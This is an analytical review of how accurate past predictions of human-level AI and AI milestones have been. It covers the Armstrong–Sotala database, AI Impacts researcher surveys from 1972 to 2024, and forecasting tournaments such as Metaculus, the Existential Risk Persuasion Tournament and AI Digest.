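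The 2012 database gave little support to the idea that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A later analysis of a corrected version of the data found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017), whereas the idea implies that older forecasters should predict much shorter waits. It might still hold for predictions about mind uploading, which would offer a more direct escape from death than human-level AI.

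In a final comparison, Armstrong and Sotala looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed. These put human-level AI about as many years ahead as predictions in the whole database did, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this doesn't follow, because the predictions that have already failed are disproportionately those that expected AI soonest.

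Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the start of 2011, all three 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions have. The failures lean towards short predictions even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. The failures would have the same mix as the whole set only if later forecasters gave shorter timelines than earlier ones. A match is therefore a sign that forecasting habits changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

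### The mistake about experts

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, where 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala had reported the same numbers for experts and non-experts.

The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who built a model or gave an argument counted as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Because the groups were mixed in this way, the similarity between them is almost no evidence about the effect of expertise.

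Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a reply and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He argued that their broader conclusion, that experts are poor at predicting AI's arrival, still holds for other reasons. Experts disagree widely, and many past predictions have failed. Psychologists have also found that people develop good judgement mainly on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and forecasters get no quick feedback on predictions of human-level AI.

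These grounds are reasonable but weaker than they sound. When two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one must be badly wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the middle of the group's dates could still be informative. The psychological research suggests that experts will do badly here, but not how badly.

### The corrected collection

Grace's research project, AI Impacts, had already cleaned up the database in 2015, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the project removed duplicates, survey results recorded as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed entries that weren't about general AI or came from biased sources, and added a few that the original search had missed.

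AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each forecaster: the latest year in which they implied human-level AI probably would not exist, and the earliest year in which they implied it probably would. Someone who says "not by 2080" supplies only the first date, while someone who says "around 2045" supplies 2045 for both. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively. Both averages were 2067, but a few extreme predictions pulled them up.

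The year by which people thought AI more likely than not was probably somewhat earlier than 2037, because the collection can record a later date than a person expects. If someone who expects AI by 2020 is asked only whether it will arrive by 2060 and says yes, the collection records 2060. Both medians are still in the future, so at least half of the predicted dates have not arrived, and nobody can yet calculate a typical signed error for the collection.

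Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which makes the similarity less striking.

Six predictions from before 1980 do stand out, because all of them gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters tended to predict similar waits, each early prediction would have an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The true figure is higher if 1980 was chosen as the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, the pattern fits the over-optimism of the first AI researchers, though it may be limited to people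 who published dates. The median answer was fifty years in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, which had about ten times as many respondents as there are early predictions.

The differences between groups are larger. AI Impacts separated people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The table gives the median year by which each group, in predictions made since 2000, considered human-level AI more likely than not. It also gives the share of predictions that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, from a tally Armstrong made after Grace found the error.

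| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

Armstrong's percentages seem to include some predictions from before 2000, but the samples are still tiny. The 13% for "others" is probably one person out of eight. In these figures, predictions cluster at around 20 years mainly among AGI researchers and futurists, and much less among AI researchers who worked on narrower problems. The proper comparison therefore suggests that different kinds of forecaster give different dates, contrary to the 2012 paper.

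### Who is in the collection

Muehlhauser objected that the 65 predictions come from too narrow a group of people to support strong conclusions. He counted five by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He classed 29 as "other".

Those numbers add up to 75, not 65. The count for "other" should probably be 19, because Muehlhauser wrote that the three named groups make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 predictions are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. His objection would still hold with that correction.

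The groups also overlap socially. MIRI commissioned the search and had created the website where Kruel published most of his interviews, and one of MIRI's founders was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included a Fields medallist and a historian, but they answered similar questions at about the same time. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found rather different predictions.

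*Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, quotes an AI Impacts estimate that about 1,300 public predictions existed by 2018. That figure includes survey responses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 65, but it suggests that a different search might find many more.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

The cluster at around 20 years is the basis of a familiar joke about AI. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that people in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since receded by one year per year. He called two decades a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it is soon enough to attract attention but distant enough to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the risk a bold prediction poses to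 their reputation.

If people choose dates for these reasons, the dates contain no information about AI. But the expected date can also recede for someone who is reasoning correctly. Suppose the chance that human-level AI arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already, is always p. The chance of n years passing without it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The median wait is the n at which this equals one half, so for a median of 20 years p must be 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or about 3.4%.

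A forecaster who believes human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year might say "20 years" in 1960. If it hasn't arrived by 1980, the forecaster will say "20 years" again, and will keep saying so until it does. Radioactive atoms behave the same way. As Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, the median remaining time is the same from any starting point only if the risk is constant.

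Sixty years without success is three of these 20-year periods, so its probability is 0.5³, or one in eight. For the 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2026, the probability is about one in eleven. That would be somewhat unlucky, but a forecaster could easily have made a reasonable prediction in 1956 and had to repeat it ever since.

This defence works only if the forecaster is certain of p. Someone who is unsure should lower their estimate after each year of failure, because long waits are more likely if p is small. Tom Davidson worked out a way to do this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI, and updates the estimate with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession.

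In a simple version of the rule, a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/N lowers it to 1/(N + n) after n years without success. If the starting chance is 1/30, the median wait is 29 years. After 60 years without success, the chance is 1/90 and the median wait is 89 years. The median date has moved two years later for every year that passed. Good's forecast happened to move at the same rate between 1962 and 1970.

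By this standard, people who keep saying "20 years" need some good news to offset the failures. They may have had some, since computers became vastly faster over those decades and researchers invented better methods. The forecast could have stayed at 20 years because progress and disappointment cancelled out, or because forecasters ignored both. Since the pattern fits either explanation, it is only weak evidence of irrationality.

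The long wait is much stronger evidence against anyone who was confident. Compare three people who each kept the same view for sixty years:

| View, repeated throughout | Chance of 60 years without human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 90% chance within 20 years | 0.1% |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 12.5% |
| 50% chance within 200 years | 81% |

Sixty years without human-level AI favour a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years over one who gave it 90%, by 125 to 1. They also favour a forecaster with a 200-year median over one with a 20-year median, by 6.5 to 1, so the 20-year forecasters can be defended only in part.

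None of this determines the chance of human-level AI next year, because that chance can change from year to year. It could have been close to zero in 1960, when computers were far too slow, and be high today. The joke also no longer describes what people predict. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* notes that forecasts have generally been getting shorter, so the expected date is no longer moving further away.

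### Why the recorded dates may be too early

Even if every forecast in a collection is sensible, the average could be too early if people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to become experts. Suppose that well-informed people would guess dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2090 and that the right answer is 2060. If only those who guess a date before 2050 find the field exciting enough to join, the experts' average guess will be about 2040, which is twenty years too early, even though the average for the whole group is right.

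AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups to estimate how large this effect could be. The median date from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers, which was several decades earlier than the median from the handful of people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the effect, since people who work on AGI may expect it sooner partly because they understand it better. That explanation will look right if human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s.

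Publication bias can make the recorded dates earlier still. People rarely write books predicting that nothing dramatic will happen for a century, and readers worry more about a machine that might arrive in ten years than one that might arrive in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also describes how someone collecting predictions can miss the longer ones without noticing. If ten writers who each expect AI in a different decade of the century write books about life in 2050, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may have no reason to.

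The original MIRI data contained a version of this mistake. Kurzweil had bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but it left out the people who chose the other two answers.

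Surveys have less of this problem because they ask everyone the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys gave dates within the range of the matching statements, and the other four gave dates from two years earlier to 23 years later. AI Impacts estimated the overall gap at between zero and two decades, and judged that publication makes the median statement less than a decade too early.

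That estimate is very rough. Both sides of the comparison include answers from Kruel's interviews, which would tend to hide a difference. Some researchers might also give later dates than they privately expect, or none at all, to protect their reputations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's remark that his colleagues were wary of the field's past predictions and worked hard to stay respectable.

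Forecasters may also have misjudged the problem, as the first AI researchers clearly did. Most of the dates those researchers gave for human-level AI passed more than 30 years ago, while the two selection effects together would shift a typical date by less than 30 years, if AI Impacts' estimates are about right.

Most predictions made since 2000 are not yet due, so the main reason to treat them as too early is selection bias in who makes predictions and which ones get published. The size of the correction depends on why AGI researchers gave earlier dates than their colleagues. If they were more optimistic by temperament, the typical predicted date should move later by as much as two or three decades. If they knew something their colleagues didn't, only publication bias needs correcting, and that moves the date by less than ten years.

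## How have surveys of AI researchers fared?

Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of the bias towards early dates that affects published predictions, but the answers can change by decades with the wording of the question. Most of the dates researchers give for human-level AI have not yet arrived, so the best test is how well they have predicted milestones. Their recent forecasts of milestones in language and mathematics were years or decades too late.

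### The surveys since 1972

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, including early versions of AI Impacts' own series. The table shows the most cited ones.

| Survey | Sample | What respondents dated | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Computer with adult human-level intelligence | 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, in four groups | Machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050, depending on the group |
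| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI / full automation of labour | 2061 / 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI / full automation of labour | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI / full automation of labour | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 |

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Accounts disagree about how many people answered, but AI Impacts gives 67. It reports that fewer than a third of them expected human-level AI within 20 years, almost another third expected it in about 50 years, and the rest expected it later.

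Michie's survey is the only one in the table whose median date for human-level AI has passed. By the standard of HLMI, the median was at least four years too early and the optimistic minority at least 34. But "adult human level" is a looser standard than HLMI, and if the language models of the mid-2020s meet it, the 1972 median was remarkably good.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed people at two conferences, one on AGI and one on the philosophy of AI, as well as members of a Greek AI association and 29 of the 100 leading AI researchers they approached. Response rates ranged from 10% to 65%, and the AGI conference probably attracted optimists. All four groups gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by the early 2020s. It did not arrive by then, but if the 10% estimate was right, there was a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

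The AI Impacts surveys are larger and more careful. In 2023, the project invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and the project offered payment to encourage uninterested researchers to reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace, who leads the project, still describes the answers as rough estimates.

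The most recent survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Earlier that year, Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 results as the latest from a large survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the new answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' predicted date for advanced AI moved earlier again.

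### How one survey gives several dates

Although high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour should arrive close together, respondents have put full automation much later each time, by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than people thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

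The form of the answer matters too. Some respondents gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version) and the others gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years version). Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Milestone | Median wait for a 50% chance | Median chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
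| Full automation of labour | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Respondents were assigned one of the two versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The fixed-probabilities group typically gave even odds of HLMI within 20 years, while the fixed-years group typically gave 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away in the fixed-years version. A reader could truthfully report from this survey that researchers see even odds of human-level AI within 20 years, or that they give it a one-in-ten chance within 50.

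The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". He thinks respondents in both cases made up an opinion on the spot. Many AI researchers spend their careers on something like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines will be able to do everything.

Surveys can also ask researchers about past progress instead of asking for predictions. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Most said 10% or less, a pace at which reaching human level would take 200 years or more in total. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents a similar question in 2023, and the median projection was that the respondent's own area would reach human level in 19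 years. Hanson's sample was tiny and the field had sped up between the two surveys, but a method that gives 200 years in one survey and 19 in another is not a reliable alternative to asking for predictions.

### From three answers to one curve

The single date that newspapers quote also depends on the statistical method. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, but the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three. They choose the curve that minimises Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability the respondent stated for a given year and p̂ᵢ is the curve's value for that year.

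This formula treats a gap of ten percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale, which can badly distort answers near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point, the pooled result hardly changed, so the poor fits matter less than they appear to.

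The method of combining the curves matters much more. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 2%, 5%, 20%, 75% and 98%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, so a minority confident that HLMI will come soon can raise the pooled curve in the early years, and a minority of doubters lowers it in later years. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the averaged curve for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents gave extremely distant dates.

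Adamczewski took the median instead and pooled the answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Its 50% date is 26 years later than the headline date of 2047, which came from the same respondents' answers.

The later date may not be better. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. If respondents misunderstood one question, pooling mixes those bad answers with good answers to the other. But he also found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date, so the public mostly hears the earlier date.

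His firmest recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%, a range too wide for any single date to summarize well.

### The 13-year shift

The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Among other surveys, Toby Walsh's in 2017 found a median of 2061 among AI experts, and one by the research group GovAI in 2019 found 2059. Anyone reading these results in late 2022 could have taken 2060 for a stable consensus.

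In the 2022 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant, and they were not due to the larger sample, since researchers from the newly added venues held similar opinions to the rest. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

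The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of how close human-level AI was without changing their view of the steps towards it very much.

The 13-year shift also sounds more dramatic than the change in near-term odds. The pooled forecast in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, seven years ahead, and the 2023 forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027, four years ahead. Spread evenly over those periods, the chance rose from about 1.5% a year to about 2.6%. Someone planning for the next decade should have become more concerned, but not as much as the 13-year figure implied.

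Although news as big as ChatGPT can justify a large revision, most of what it could do was already within reach of the leading laboratories when the 2022 survey took place, and the respondents, as AI researchers, were well placed to know that. The earlier surveys' agreement on a date around 2060 seems to have reflected shared habits of thought more than knowledge, so a stable median is not good evidence that the date is right.

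The forecast date can also obscure changes in how long researchers expect to wait. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which first reported the 2022 median as 2059, notes that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Researchers' forecasts for milestones stayed closer to the same number of years away in each survey.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

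Alexander graded 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, using events up to 2023. The 2016 forecasts did very well. By his count, respondents had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

The 2022 respondents did much worse, although they had six more years of evidence. The table gives some of Alexander's results, with signed errors in years.

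| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved | 2016 error | 2022 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 0 | −8 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | −5 | −4 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 0 | −2 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | −4 | −9 |
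| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | −4 | −10 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | At least +1.5 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | At least +3 | Not due when graded |

By 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey predicted. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest predicted date was 2024, so the absence of late arrivals is meaningless. Eight of the nine came sooner than the respondents' 90% ranges allowed, which counts against their forecasts. The average error on the nine was almost six years.

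Three of the nine abilities already existed when the respondents answered. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. AI had been able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python algorithms since 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the questions as harder than they were. Alexander tested this explanation with five abilities that arrived with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had predicted that these were four to ten years away, much as they did for other tasks, so this kind of misreading can't explain the errors.

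The ChatGPT forecasts were even worse by the survey's definition of feasibility. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chooses to try. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of the survey, so those five abilities were already feasible when respondents made their forecasts.

Alexander's grading is inconsistent on two further abilities, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video. His first table lists them as achieved by 2022, but his table for the 2022 survey shows them as still to come. If the first table is right, eleven milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 survey predicted, and if the second is right, the 2016 respondents predicted too late a date for only four.

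Alexander suspects that the 2016 survey's success was partly luck. He thinks that, whatever the year, researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable: a few for tasks that sound easy, five to ten for moderately hard ones and about fifty for very hard ones. His tables fit this well. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years ahead. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had given the same number of years again, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

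Respondents were also poor at judging which milestones AI would achieve first. The correlation between the expected and actual orders was only about 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 they expected AI to achieve the Angry Birds milestone soonest, although by then it was further past its predicted date than any other.

Some of the overdue tasks are weaker evidence of overoptimism than they appear. Alexander recorded whether anyone had achieved a milestone, while the survey asked whether a leading laboratory could achieve it. Few laboratories had much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Laundry is stronger evidence, because a robot that folds it well would be worth a lot of money.

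Researchers seem to have noticed that physical work was difficult. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved their forecast for laundry from mid-2021 to 2027, and their forecast for a robot that outruns the best humans over five kilometres from 2026 to 2032. In 2022 and 2023 they also gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for the work of AI researchers.

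### The mathematics milestone

The largest errors so far are in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. By 2022 the median had moved to 2037, the largest change on Alexander's list, but that was still more than a decade too late.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Metz describes as meant to push the world's leading mathematicians (*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Either result would satisfy the milestone about journal theorems, so the 2016 forecast was at least 40 years too late and the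 2022 forecast at least 11 years too late.

The surveys also asked when AI would solve problems of exactly this rank. The median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to Todd. AI Impacts published that forecast in the same month that OpenAI published its proof, so the forecast was already about 28 years too late.

The question's wording makes the forecast hard to defend. The 2023 version covers long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, and AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year. The prize problems are therefore only an example of the difficulty required, and an AI need not meet the conditions for winning the prize. A stricter question can reasonably have a later answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, had a median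 of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. Even if Alpöge's guidance disqualifies the Riemann proof, that objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI's agents found.

Nor was this a single lucky result. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, by Todd's account.

A median of 2054 still left some chance of an early success. If researchers in December 2024 thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it came, a median wait of 29 years implies that they gave it a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1.75/29), or about 4%, of coming within the 21 months it took. Someone who had given it a 40% chance would then have assigned ten times as much probability to what happened as the typical respondent did. The researchers' real spread of probabilities may have been wider or narrower.

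The median forecast for solving a problem of this kind had also risen, from 27 years in 2023 to about 29 years a year later, although AI had improved at mathematics in the meantime. The increase is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that researchers saw the breakthrough coming.

The 2023 answers are also inconsistent. HLMI requires machines to do every task that people do, including solving hard mathematical problems, yet respondents put HLMI in 2047 and a machine solving a Millennium Prize problem around 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and three years is a small difference in such long forecasts. But because HLMI also requires tasks such as wiring a house, its date should have been well after the date for mathematics.

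A bigger survey would not have prevented these errors. The 2023 sample was almost four times as large as the 2022 sample, so the margin of error around the pooled forecast shrank. Grace and colleagues note that the narrower margin reflects a better estimate of what the average researcher thinks, and that researchers did not agree any more than before.

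## How well do forecasting tournaments and expert panels predict near-term AI progress?

Researchers face no penalty for answering a survey carelessly. Forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to get better answers by setting firm deadlines, scoring the forecasts and often paying for accuracy. Five of these exercises have produced enough results on AI to judge. Their forecasters usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, but the errors ranged from trivial to very large, and some forecasts were too high.

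### The Metaculus tournament of 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Another forecasting platform, Hypermind, ran the same questions in parallel. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using Metaculus's combined forecast as each question closed.

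To test for bias, Prieto checked where each outcome fell within the range that Metaculus had forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should land at every percentile equally often, so half should be above the median. The 69 outcomes fitted that pattern, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. AI improved faster on benchmarks than forecast, while computing power and the number of new research papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly below forecast, by a margin that chance could explain.

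Prieto had doubts about whether these results show that AI was improving at tests faster than it was changing anything else. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

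The forecasts were not very accurate. Prieto scored them with a log score, which is zero for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range and rises with the probability placed near the true value. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. When forecasts overestimated progress, they tended to do so by a lot. In a well-calibrated set, outcomes fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th, but here more outcomes fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

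### The MATH and MMLU contest

Forecasters first greatly underestimated AI progress in a smaller contest. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked superforecasters at Hypermind to predict the best scores AI would achieve by June 2022 on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has competition problems for strong high-school students. Ajeya Cotra reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

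| Benchmark | Best score when contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. They had some reason to, because the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that larger models alone would not bring much progress. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was even lower, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

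A year later Steinhardt forecast the scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. Two results are too few to establish calibration, but they suggest that a forecaster can learn quickly from a large error.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

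The largest test of superforecasters against specialists began in 2022. In four stages over four months, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted both accurate predictions and written arguments that would improve other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

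| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the same improvement in language models produced all four.

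The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also more optimistic about AI, where optimism made their forecasts more accurate, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism as well as knowledge.

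Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule would have predicted MATH scores very badly, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and the institute attributes the rules' success partly to this.

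The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but these results support neither the people who worry most about AI nor those who worry least.

Discussion did not always improve the forecasts. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the tournament's report commented on Planned Obsolescence that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the others. In 2023, Cotra thought a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

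In December 2024, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* gave a median date of November 2025. Their forecast was within months of the actual achievement, though the question was slightly stricter because it required the model to be public. Three years earlier, such a result had seemed a remote possibility.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

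Forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted 2025 benchmark results much more accurately than those who expected slower progress. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

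| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
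| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

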